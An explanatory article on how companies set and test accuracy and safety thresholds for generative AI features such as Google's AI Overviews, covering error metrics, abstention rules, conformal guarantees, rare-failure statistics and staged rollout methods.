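# Launch thresholds for generative AI features in mass consumer products

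## What a launch threshold is

A launch threshold is the level of quality or safety that a product feature must reach before the company releases it to more people. A company may state its threshold, but more often outsiders have to infer it from what the company released, what it held back and what it said about its tests.

Any software can have a launch threshold, but choosing one is awkward for generative AI (software that composes new text or images instead of looking up stored ones). Unlike a calculator, generative features so far cannot be right every time. Google tells users in its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that its AI answers "can and will make mistakes". A company that releases such a feature has therefore decided, openly or not, how many mistakes it will accept.

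In a staged rollout, a company releases a feature to successively larger groups and checks its measurements between steps, so each step can have a different threshold. In a rollback, a company withdraws all or part of a released feature or reduces its reach. This suggests that the feature turned out worse than the company would tolerate, or that the company changed its mind about what it tolerates, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which.

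The best documented case is AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places at or near the top of many search results pages. They are a default-on feature, meaning one that users get without asking for it, whether or not they can turn it off. Users cannot turn off AI Overviews, which Google classes as a core part of Search. Google offers only a "Web" filter, which people can select after a search to see plain links. This was still the case in autumn 2026, when *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) described the workarounds and *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews* (Tangermann, 2026) criticized the lack of an off switch.

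### What changes inside an existing product

Chatbot users choose to put a question to a machine, whereas people who type the same question into Google choose to search the web and get an AI answer with the results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives this difference as its reason for studying the feature, since people encounter it passively and many may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading.

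Google has treated the difference as relevant to how many errors are tolerable. In March 2025 it introduced AI Mode, a conversational version of Search that answers far more queries than AI Overviews did at the time. Google conceded in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode "won't always get it right" and gave this as its reason for starting with people who had opted in and who then had to click to reach it. This implies that a feature people choose to use can launch at a lower standard than one that appears automatically.

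The company's reputation also matters. People seeing an AI Overview for the first time don't know how often it makes mistakes, so they have only their years of experience with Google to go by. In a blog post at the end of May 2024, Google wrote that people trust Search to provide accurate information. That trust helps a new feature at launch, but it also puts more at risk than launching a new chatbot would, because a bad overview may reduce people's confidence in the search results below it.

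The remaining difference is scale, because a feature added to a popular product can reach that product's existing users, while a chatbot has to attract its own. Google introduced what became AI Overviews in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, at first only to people who signed up for Search Labs, its program for trying unfinished features. Before the general launch, Google also tested the feature on a share of its search traffic, which included people who had not signed up. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) dates both the new name and the US launch to May 2024. Within days, some absurd answers had gone viral, including the famous suggestion to put glue on pizza. Google reported more than a billion users by March 2025. In July 2025 it reported over 2 billion a month, up from 1.5 billion a quarter earlier, across more than 200 countries and territories and 40 languages, according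 to Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*.

The newer figure for AI Overviews is 2.5 billion monthly active users. Pichai (2026) gave it in *I/O 2026*, his speech as Google's chief executive to the company's developer conference in May 2026, along with a figure of 900 million for the Gemini app, Google's own chatbot. The two numbers probably measure different kinds of behaviour, since a user of the Gemini app has at least opened it, whereas a person can presumably become a "user" of AI Overviews just by searching for something. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, in July, Pichai (2026) gave no further count and announced that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience, which may make a separate count harder to obtain.

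### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems automatically decide whether to show an AI overview for each query, a decision called triggering. Google's two conditions are that the overview should add something beyond what Search already offers and that the company should have "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google therefore applied one threshold to the feature as a whole when it launched, and its systems apply another to each query.

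Google also withholds overviews from whole types of query, a practice known as query exclusion. It aims to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news. It also tries to limit them in data voids, which are queries for which the web has little reliable material. Xu and colleagues point out that Google publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds, so outsiders can learn them only by submitting many queries and checking the results.

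Users' past behaviour also affects whether an overview appears. Robby Stein, a vice president of product at Google Search, told CNN that the system tries overviews on a kind of query and stops showing them if people do not engage, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Overviews Show Less When Users Don't Engage*. He gave the example of searches for an athlete's name, where people mostly wanted photos, a biography and social media links, and ignored the summary.

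The next step is retrieval, the gathering of pages for the answer to draw on. Rijo describes a technique that Google calls query fan-out, in which the system runs several related searches on subtopics of the original question and pools the results, rather than just taking the ten links it would have shown anyway. Google also has a tool called FastSearch, according to a US court opinion of September 2025 quoted by Search Engine Journal. FastSearch quickly produces a limited set of results for uses such as grounding language models, which means giving them source text to write from. One commentator quoted there guesses that it skips many of the spam and quality checks of ordinary Search. The pool of sources does seem to differ from the ordinary one, since Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains that overviews cited were missing from the first page of results for the same query.

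A customised version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, then writes the summary from this material, working with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Google says it built the feature to show only information that top web results support, and that overviews therefore rarely invent things the way chatbots do. It says errors usually happen because the system misread the query, missed a nuance in a page or had little good material. Finally, Google adds links to supporting pages and displays the result.

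The order of these steps is simplified. Google can hardly be confident in a response without some idea of what it would contain, so it may well make part of the triggering decision late in the process. Xu and colleagues did find results pages that showed the AI Overview icon next to a message that no overview was available.

### What counts as an error, and out of what

Suppose someone searches for "how high is Kilimanjaro" and gets this answer: "Kilimanjaro is 5,895 metres high. It is in Tanzania. It is the highest mountain in Africa. About 50,000 people try to climb it each year." The only page it cites supports the first three claims but has no information about climbers. The answer scores as follows.

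| Measure | What it divides by what | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy rate | Answers that correctly answer the question asked, out of all answers | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Claim support, counted by statement | Statements that the cited pages back up, out of all statements | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Claim support, counted by answer | Answers with every statement backed up, out of all answers | 0 of 1 (0%) |
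| Policy violation rate | Queries whose AI answer breaks the company's own content rules, out of all queries with an AI answer | 0 of 1 (0%) |

The error rate of this answer is therefore 0%, 25% or 100%. If a feature produced only answers like this one, its company could truthfully report perfect accuracy, while a critic could truthfully say that every answer contained an unsupported statement.

The number of climbers may still be right, since claim support concerns whether the cited pages back up a statement, not whether the statement is true. A cited page can also support a false statement. One of the overviews that embarrassed Google in May 2024 gave a nonsensical answer to a question about how many rocks to eat. By Google's account, it faithfully linked to a site that had republished a piece of satire, and that page did support the answer.

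Even when people agree on a measure, they can disagree about what to count in its numerator. Xu and colleagues split the overviews they collected into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. They call 11.0% unsupported, but the cited pages contradicted or conflicted with only 4.1%. The text the researchers could retrieve did not address the other unsupported claims.

The denominator matters just as much. Suppose an AI answer appears on 200 of 1,000 searches and is wrong on 10. The feature is wrong in 5% of its answers and on 1% of searches. Now suppose the company stops answering 40 of the harder queries, which accounted for 6 of the mistakes. That leaves 4 wrong answers out of 160, or 2.5%. The error rate has halved, though the model is no better. The activation rate, the share of a given set of queries on which an AI answer appears, has fallen from 20% to 16%. An accuracy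 rate is therefore hard to interpret without the activation rate.

Activation rates need the same caution, because they depend heavily on which queries are in the "given set". Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Among the queries phrased as questions, the share was 64.7%.

Google reported finding policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million "unique queries" that produced an overview. If "unique" has its ordinary meaning, a query counts once whether one person or a million people type it. The figure would then measure the share of distinct queries that led to a violation, not how many people saw one. It also counts only the violations that Google found.

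### Four forms of threshold

Companies can set a threshold in at least four ways. Google's public statements contain some version of each, but these are implied thresholds at best. The company presents them as descriptions of its systems or results of its tests, and it has not said which result would have stopped the launch.

The simplest launch threshold is an accuracy floor, a minimum accuracy rate on an agreed sample of queries, such as "at least 95% of answers correct". An outsider with the sample and the grading rules could check such a floor, which may be part of why companies are reluctant to publish one. Google's requirement of "high confidence" before an overview appears works like a floor for the individual query, but without a number. A floor can also vary by subject. Google says it requires more reliable supporting sources for "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) queries, where bad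 information could damage someone's health, finances or safety. A floor distinguishes poorly between minor and serious mistakes, because a wrong release date for a film counts as much as a wrong dose of a medicine.

A company can set its threshold at parity with an existing feature instead of naming a number. Google wrote in May 2024 that its tests showed an accuracy rate for AI Overviews "on par with" that of featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already displayed in search results. The comparison makes some sense, because Google and, more or less, the public had tolerated the error rate of featured snippets for years. But Google published neither rate, so readers can't tell how accurate either feature is. Equal error rates also don't mean equal harm. At the same error rate, a feature that appears on twice as many searches produces twice as many wrong answers. Mistakes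 in AI Overviews may also be harder to spot, because a summary that blends several pages gives the reader more to check than an extract from one.

A ceiling on severe failures limits only the worst mistakes. Google's figure of fewer than one policy violation per 7 million unique queries with overviews fits this form, where a violation means content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. At that rate, a billion such queries would produce at most about 143 violations. An accuracy rate of 99% would still leave 10 million wrong answers among the same billion. Both rates could be true at once, so a reader who mistakes the violation rate for the general error rate will be badly misled.

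Such a ceiling is also very hard to test before a launch. To be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 7 million, a company would have to check about 21 million randomly sampled answers and find no violations. Human graders cannot check that many. Automatic filters can, but they miss violations they weren't designed to detect. Google admitted after its own extensive testing that nothing is quite like having millions of people use the feature.

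The last form is a gain in user satisfaction. A company launches or keeps the feature if people are happier with it than without it. Google says that people who use AI Overviews search more and are more satisfied with their results, and the engagement test that Stein described applies a similar standard continuously to each kind of query. Unlike an error count, this standard takes the feature's usefulness into account, and a feature can be worth having despite some mistakes. Google's evidence for the gain is thin, because the company has given no figure and people who use overviews may differ in unrelated ways from people who skip them. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment that found no compensating improvement in users' reported satisfaction.

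A deeper difficulty is that satisfaction reflects only the mistakes people notice. The person who asked about Kilimanjaro would probably press the thumbs-up button under the overview even if the height it gave were wrong by a few hundred metres.

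## The theory of an acceptable error rate

People can pay for a mistake without ever noticing it, so the theory starts from what mistakes cost and not from how satisfied users are. Suppose a correct answer is worth *b* to the user, a wrong one costs *c*, and showing no answer is worth nothing. If the system's answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. That is above zero when

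*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

and otherwise the company should withhold the answer.

If a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good (*c* = *b*), the threshold is 0.5, and any answer that is more likely right than wrong is worth showing. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 0.9, and at 99 times it is 0.99. The threshold stays below 1 however large *c* is, so the rule always permits some mistakes.

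Suppose a system is 95% sure of two answers, one about how long to boil potatoes and one about how much paracetamol a child can take. Let *b* be the benefit of showing a right answer and *c* the harm of showing a wrong one. If *c* = *b* for the potatoes, showing the answer is worth 0.95*b* − 0.05*b* = 0.9*b*. If *c* = 99*b* for the paracetamol, it is worth 0.95*b* − 4.95*b* = −4*b*. A company that used a 90% confidence threshold for both would hide cooking answers that are 80% likely to be right, which are worth showing, and would show dose answers that do more harm than good.

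The rule dates back to at least Chow (1957), *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, which sought the best design for a machine that reads printed characters, some too degraded to read with certainty. Chow weighted the consequences of each decision, including rejecting a character instead of guessing, and minimised the expected loss. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the usual modern form of Chow's rule, in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *d*, which is below 0.5. The machine should reject whenever its best guess has a probability of 1 − *d* or less. This is the same rule in other units. Compared with a correct answer, silence loses *b* and a mistake loses *b* + *c*, so dividing by *b* + *c* makes *d* equal to *b*/(*b* + *c*) and 1 − *d* equal to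 *c*/(*b* + *c*). *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection loss vary from one input to the next, which a search engine needs if it answers queries about both potatoes and paracetamol.

Putting a number on *c* is the hard part. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) says that the penalty for a mistake should ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For example, a nurse and a worried parent may type the same question about a dose, but the same wrong answer may not be equally harmful to both. The company's *c* also differs from the user's. A mistake that nobody traces back to the company does it almost no harm, while a harmless but absurd answer that goes viral can do it a lot of damage. A company that applies the rule using its own *c*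 will therefore tend to be too lax about mistakes that go untraced and too strict about harmless ones that could embarrass it.

The rule also needs an accurate *p*. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of input. So a search company might want different thresholds for two subjects if its system is overconfident about one of them, even if mistakes are equally harmful in both.

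### When the alternative is a page of links

A search engine that withholds an AI answer doesn't leave the user with nothing. The user gets a page of links, which takes some effort to read and can also mislead. Say that the user finds the right answer there with probability *q*, comes away with a wrong one with probability *w*, and spends effort worth *k*. The links are then worth *V* = *qb* − *wc* − *k*, and the AI answer has to beat *V* instead of zero. The threshold becomes

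*p* > (*c* + *V*)/(*b* + *c*)

The table applies this to two invented sets of users, with the effort at 0.1*b* in both.

| Cost of a mistake | Threshold if the alternative is nothing | Threshold if all users of the links leave with an answer, 95% of them a right one | Threshold if 90% leave with a right answer, 1% with a wrong one and 9% with none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
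| 9*b* | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.971 |
| 99*b* | 0.99 | 0.949 | 0.988 |

When the alternative to an AI answer is a page of links rather than nothing, the accuracy threshold for the potato question rises a lot, because an answer that is 60% likely to be right is better than nothing but much worse than a decent recipe site. The threshold for the paracetamol question falls, by an amount that depends on what people do when the links don't settle the matter. If they go ahead with a wrong figure, the AI answer only needs to be about as accurate as the links, which allows an error rate of about 5%. If they give up and ring a pharmacist, the tolerable error rate is about 1%. To set a threshold for dangerous queries, a company therefore needs to know how often people who fail to find an answer do something safe instead, as well as how accurate the AI answers and the links are.

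AI Overviews complicate the calculation because the links remain underneath. For users who read on, a wrong overview does less harm than *c*, since some of them will catch the mistake, but a right one also saves them less effort.

### Answering some queries and not others

Researchers study this kind of withholding as selective classification. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a system in which one part makes a prediction and another decides whether to release it. Coverage is the share of predictions that the system releases, which for AI answers is the activation rate. Selective risk is, in the simplest case, the share of released predictions that are wrong. Raising the cut-off for release usually reduces both, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other.

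In this example, a system receives 1,000 queries. It is 99.5% sure of its answer on 400 of them, 95% sure on 300, 80% sure on 200 and 60% sure on 100, and these confidence levels match how often it is right. The last three columns give the total value of the answers under the simple rule, where showing nothing is worth zero.

| Lowest confidence shown | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Value if *c* = *b* | Value if *c* = 9*b* | Value if *c* = 99*b* |
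| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1,000 | 97 | 9.7% | 806*b* | 30*b* | −8,700*b* |
| 80% | 900 | 57 | 6.3% | 786*b* | 330*b* | −4,800*b* |
| 95% | 700 | 17 | 2.4% | 666*b* | 530*b* | −1,000*b* |
| 99.5% | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 396*b* | 380*b* | 200*b* |

The best cut-off for the cheapest mistakes is the worst one for the most expensive.

Companies that don't want to estimate what a mistake costs them can pick a point on the curve in other ways. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two. They can cap the error rate and answer as many queries as possible, or fix the coverage and make as few mistakes as possible. With a cap of 3%, the system in the table answers 700 queries. If a product manager has instead promised to answer 90% of queries, it makes 57 mistakes. Growth targets for an AI feature have the same effect as fixing the coverage.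 Improving the curve itself requires a better model, better sources or a better estimate of confidence.

### Why models answer when they should not

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attribute language models' tendency to guess to both their training and the tests used to evaluate them. In the first stage of training, a model learns the statistical patterns of a large body of text. They prove that the error rate in producing valid text is, roughly, at least twice the error rate in judging whether a given text is valid. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage.

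Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. On those nine, a wrong answer scores no lower than "I don't know". This is the cost-based rule with *c* = 0, which sets the threshold at zero, so the model should always guess. Letting the model search the web reduces the number of mistakes, but under this scoring it should still guess when the search finds nothing convincing, as happens in a search engine's data voids.

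"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. The best strategy is then to answer only when confidence exceeds *t*, as in the cost-based rule with *b* = 1.

So far, models are bad at following instructions to answer only when their confidence exceeds a stated threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports a case study in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four would have scored better by never answering. Moon also tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place,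 raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. These models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the number. Large models clearly do better, but a company that wants a particular error rate has good reason to apply the cut-off outside the model.

### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

Several methods set such a cut-off from data and come with a proof about the resulting error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a target error rate and a tolerated chance of exceeding it, then look for the cut-off that lets the model answer the most queries within those limits.

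Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that works with any model and is simple enough to do by hand. In the case of AI answers, the company would take *n* past queries, grade the system's answer to each one, and count how many wrong answers it would have shown at each possible cut-off. It then picks the lowest cut-off at which

(wrong answers shown + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α

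where α is the target. With 999 graded queries and a target of 2%, this allows 19 wrong answers. The added 1 treats the next query, which nobody has graded, as if it were certain to go wrong. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong answer on that next query is then at most 2%.

That 2% is a share of all queries, including those that get no answer. If the system answers half of them, up to 4% of the answers users see may be wrong. The basic method can't directly target the error rate among the answers shown, because it only works for a loss that never grows as the cut-off gets stricter. A stricter cut-off can raise this error rate by removing proportionally more right answers than wrong ones. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) gives guarantees about both the answers shown and how often the model answers. The method's answers were right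 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets, the best result among the methods compared, so a valid guarantee can still leave a quarter of answers wrong.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1% of queries concern drug doses, every dose answer could be wrong without breaking a 2% limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to satisfy several limits at once by calculating the cut-off each limit requires and using the strictest. A company could instead calibrate dose queries separately, but strict limits require many graded queries. For a 0.1% limit, the formula requires at least 999, even if the system would have shown no wrong answers.

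### What happens when the queries change

All of this depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Roughly, it means that if someone shuffled the graded queries together with the future ones, nobody could tell from the data which were which. In a question-answering experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a target loss of 0.3 and got an average of 0.2996 over 1,000 random splits of the data. Splitting the data at random guaranteed exchangeability in that experiment, but nothing about a product launch guarantees that future queries will be exchangeable with the graded ones.

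Suppose a company calibrates its system to a 2% error rate, and after launch 5% of queries are of a kind the company never graded, such as questions about something that happened that morning. If the system confidently gets all of these wrong, the error rate rises to 0.95 × 2% + 5% = 6.9%. The launch itself can cause such a change. People who learn that a search engine answers full questions may start typing longer ones, pranksters look for queries that produce nonsense, and spammers write pages for the system to quote.

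Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a partial remedy. If the company knows how the mix of queries has changed, it can give more weight to the graded queries that have become more common. This works only if the old pool contained such queries and the right answer to each has stayed the same. Breaking news meets neither condition, which is a good reason to exclude it outright instead of relying on a confidence score.

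Experiments with language models support this concern. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested guarantees for systems that write answers from retrieved text. With a small Llama model as the scorer, the guarantees frequently failed on all three datasets when the calibration data came from a different source than the test questions. Some scoring methods that had looked robust with another model did worse with this one, so a company can't assume that a method will stay reliable after a model upgrade. Moon found a similar problem with an external cut-off based on each model's estimate of how likely its own answer was to be correct. When the cut-off was calibrated on one set of trivia questions and applied to another, it scored worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

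Even if the questions stay the same, the guarantee can fail when engineers change how the model runs. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the numerical precision and randomness setting of eight small models and found that tests on the original settings substantially overstated the models' reliability in use. Companies routinely make such changes to save money. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) warns in its ethics statement against quoting certified risk bounds without stating the exchangeability assumption, a warning that applies especially to search engines.

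### Failures too rare to find in a test

A test may contain no severe mistakes even if the feature sometimes makes them. If the true rate of severe mistakes is *r*, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after *n* checks with no severe mistakes, a company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*.

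After 10,000 ratings with no severe errors, a company knows only that the severe error rate is probably below 1 in 3,300. At a billion answers a day, that could still mean 300,000 severe errors a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that. To support a figure like Google's 1 in 7 million, the company would need 21 million checks with no severe errors. At a minute each, they would take 350,000 hours, or about 175 years of full-time work. If one check finds a severe error, the upper bound on the rate rises from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of checks, and the company needs 33 million checks.

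The same arithmetic applies to drug side effects that no patient in a trial has had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the 3/*n* rule as a regulatory requirement in that field. For any claim of "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients took part, for how long, and how thorough the detection methods were. Thorough detection matters just as much for AI answers, because the bound doubles to 6/*n* if graders recognise only half of the severe errors.

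If a company is sure that severe errors can occur only in a particular 1% of queries, it can sample from those alone and needs about 210,000 clean checks instead of 21 million. This works only if the other 99% cannot produce severe errors. A sample of medical searches, for example, would probably have missed the query that produced the advice to put glue on pizza.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extrapolation instead. It estimates each test query's chance of producing a bad response, however small, and uses the riskiest queries to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many. The forecasts were often within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive given how little data they use, but a tenfold error is the difference between 1 in 7 million and 1 in 700,000. The method also assumes that the test queries resemble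 real ones, so it can still fail when users' queries change.

### What a small rollout can detect

Releasing the feature to a small share of users produces far more answers than any team of graders could read, but somebody still has to notice the bad ones. Suppose that at full scale a feature gives a billion answers a day and makes one severe error per 10 million answers. A test on 1% of traffic would give 10 million answers a day and produce about 7 severe errors a week. If users report 1% of severe errors, the chance that nobody reports any of the 7 is 0.99⁷, or 93%. The company would most likely receive no reports of severe errors that week and expand the release.

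| Share of traffic, for one week | Severe errors | Expected reports | Chance of no report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 7 | 0.07 | 93% |
| 5% | 35 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 10% | 70 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 25% | 175 | 1.75 | 17% |
| 50% | 350 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100% | 700 | 7 | 0.1% |

At full scale the same feature makes 100 severe errors a day, and the chance of at least one report on the first day is 63%. So a feature can pass a seemingly careful test and draw reports of severe errors within days of launch, even though its error rate hasn't changed. Waiting longer at 1% doesn't help much, because the company would have to wait about 300 days for a 95% chance of at least one report. Having staff read 10,000 random answers from the test week would help even less, since the sample would have about a 0.1% chance of including any of the 7 errors.

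The numbers are invented, and the model treats reports as independent, which they aren't if one strange answer spreads on social media. The reporting rate matters most. With 10% reporting, the chance of a week with no reports at 1% of traffic falls to 48%. A company doesn't normally know its reporting rate, a problem drug safety analysts share. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* suggests repeating the calculation with reported cases multiplied by up to 10 to allow for under-reporting. In this example, the right multiplier would be 100.

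### Ramping up by formula

Software companies have formal methods for deciding when to expand a test. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes one built at LinkedIn and named for speed, quality and risk. LinkedIn ran more than 5,000 experiments a year at the time, and the average one took four steps of about six days each to reach all users. The company wanted to go faster without taking more risk.

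For each possible next step, the system estimates a risk by multiplying the relative change in a metric, the share of traffic the feature affects, and the share of users who would get it. Suppose a feature reduces successful searches by 2% on the 20% of traffic where it appears. Giving it to 25% of users carries a risk of 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.1%. If the people in charge of that metric will tolerate 0.1%, the feature can go to 25% of users but not to 50%. The formula sets a minimum value for both shares, so a terrible experience for a handful of people still counts.

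The allowed rollout steps are 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. Each day, LinkedIn runs a statistical test that leads to a recommendation to expand, stop or wait. The test is designed so that checking daily doesn't inflate the error rate. LinkedIn set it to accept up to a 20% chance of expanding a feature that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back one that was safe, because it trusted its other systems to catch bad experiments quickly. If the test is still inconclusive after seven days, the feature expands anyway. It stays at 50% for at least a week, because an even split gives the most precise comparison, and then goes to everyone unless some metric has clearly worsened.

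Xu, Duan and Huang applied the method to 484 past experiments. It would have stopped 29% of them before they reached 50% of users. The rest would have reached 50% in a median of 12 days, about half the time they actually took. It would have recommended expanding 58% of the experiments beyond 5% of users after one day, and a full week of data would not have changed any of those recommendations.

This seems a sensible trade-off for ordinary changes to a website, but it suits rare, severe errors badly. The method compares averages between users with the feature and users without it, and 7 dangerous answers among 70 million won't noticeably change any average. The rule for undecided cases makes this worse, because a lack of evidence leads to a wider release. That rule was reasonable for LinkedIn because most of its mistakes did little harm and were easy to reverse, and it could expect to see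 them in its metrics.

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) comes closer to capping harm. The company sets a total harm budget for the whole rollout and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. After each stage, an algorithm estimates the remaining budget and gives the feature to as many users as it can without too great a chance of using up the rest. If the budget runs out, the release stops. In the published version, harm is still the total change in a measured outcome relative to a control group, so severe errors can count against the budget only after someone detects them.

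Suppose the company sets such a budget for severe errors and allows 10 in the whole test. If it knows that the rate is 1 in 10 million answers, it can give about 62 million answers and stay within the budget with 95% probability. That is roughly six days at 1% of traffic. But the company runs the test because it doesn't know the rate, and if the true rate is ten times higher, it will probably use up the budget on the first day.

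### Net benefit, parity or a cap

The methods described so far all require a target, and there are at least three reasonable standards for setting one. A feature could pass if it does more good than harm overall, if it is no worse than what it replaces, or if it keeps the worst harms below a fixed limit. These standards can conflict. Suppose that in 10 million searches, links lead to 9.4 million right answers, 600,000 wrong ones and 3 severe injuries, while AI answers lead to 9.6 million right answers, 400,000 wrong ones and 10 severe injuries. If each right answer saves a minute and each wrong one wastes a minute, the AI feature saves an extra 400,000 minutes, or about 278 days, but leads to 7 more injuries. It is better overall only if an injury is no worse than losing about 40 days, which is true of a bout of food poisoning but not of a death.

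Supporters of net benefit would say that this kind of sum is unavoidable. Withholding a good feature also hurts people, such as the parent who finds a wrong dose on a forum when the AI answer would have been right. Nobody reports such cases as errors of a feature that wasn't there. Net benefit is the only one of these standards that counts them in full, and the cost-based rule follows from it. The weakness of net benefit is that somebody has to price the injuries, and the company that does this profits from the launch. The standard also lets small savings for millions of people outweigh a disaster for a few.

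Parity avoids most of the need to put a price on each harm. A staged rollout already provides the control group, so the company can compare users with and without the feature on each kind of harm separately. There is also a moral argument for parity. Users never asked for a default-on feature, but they have little to complain about if it leaves them at no greater risk than the search page they were already using. In the example, the feature passes on accuracy and fails on injuries, so the result depends on whether the company requires parity for each kind of harm or only on average. An average can also hide the fact that a feature is better than links on film trivia but worse on medicines.

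Another problem with parity is that AI errors cluster. People who follow links end up on different sites, so one site's mistake reaches only some of them, whereas a wrong AI answer may reach nearly everyone who asks that question. Two systems with equal error rates can therefore produce very different incidents, though a company can presumably fix a single widespread mistake faster than hundreds of scattered ones.

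The case for a cap is that some harms can't be justified by convenience. Saving a minute for each of 400,000 people doesn't make it acceptable to poison one who had no say in the matter. A cap also works when *c* is very uncertain, which it is most of all for the worst outcomes. But the company has to set the cap with the alternative in mind, since in the example a cap of 1 injury per 10 million searches would rule out the page of links too. The company also has to decide whether to cap the rate or the number of errors. A limit of one severe error per 10 million answers allows 100 a day at a billion daily answers, and 200 if usage doubles, while a limit of 100 a day forces the company to lower its error rate as usage grows.

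A company could combine these rules, using a cap to decide which types of query to exclude, parity by subject to decide whether to launch on the rest, and the cost-based rule to decide which individual answers to show. That order seems better than relying on net benefit alone, because it keeps the least certain valuations out of the decisions where they would matter most. Because of the 3/*n* arithmetic, the cap is the only part the company can't verify before launch, so it has to work out beforehand how it will look for severe errors afterwards and how quickly it can switch the feature off.

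## What companies disclose about launch tests and staged rollouts

Google has disclosed what kinds of tests it runs before launching a search feature, but very little about the results. In May 2024 it listed red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail), evaluations on samples of typical queries, and tests on a share of search traffic. In its March 2025 paper on AI Overviews and AI Mode, it added side-by-side comparisons and the human rating program it has long used for ordinary search results.

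These methods catch different mistakes. Suppose someone searches for "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge" and the AI answers "five days". Official British advice is to eat the rice within a day, because a bacterium that survives cooking can leave toxins in it. American advice allows several days.

### The tests Google names

Google pays quality raters to judge search results against written guidelines. For an AI Overview, a rater would presumably read the query and the answer, look up the facts and grade the answer. Google says it assesses factuality, length, format and clarity. With enough ratings of randomly chosen answers, the company can estimate an accuracy rate. But the estimate depends on raters finding out the truth, and a British rater and an American one could both check the rice answer carefully and disagree. And if the top web pages share a mistake and the AI answer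 repeats it, a rater who consults the same pages will mark it correct.

In a side-by-side comparison, a rater sees two versions of the results for one query, such as a page with an overview and one without, and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than giving a score, and because both versions are tested on the same queries, a modest sample can reveal a small difference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026) reports that Robby Stein told a CNN podcast that Google calls it a "loss" when an AI answer mixes up information. The term seems to come from these comparisons, though Stein may have meant it more loosely. A simple count of wins and losses ignores how much each one matters. A new version that wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons, loses 350 and ties 100 looks clearly better, even if most of the wins come from a tidier layout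 and five of the losses are dangerous.

Red-teamers can find severe failures that are too rare to turn up in a random sample. Google says its red-teaming included new approaches to problems specific to generative AI. But red-teaming can't measure how often ordinary users will meet a problem. If 50 of 1,000 attacks succeed, that 5% rate depends on how skilled the attackers are. Red-teamers also look mainly where they expect trouble, such as slurs and bomb recipes, so they are unlikely to test ordinary questions, such as one about rice.

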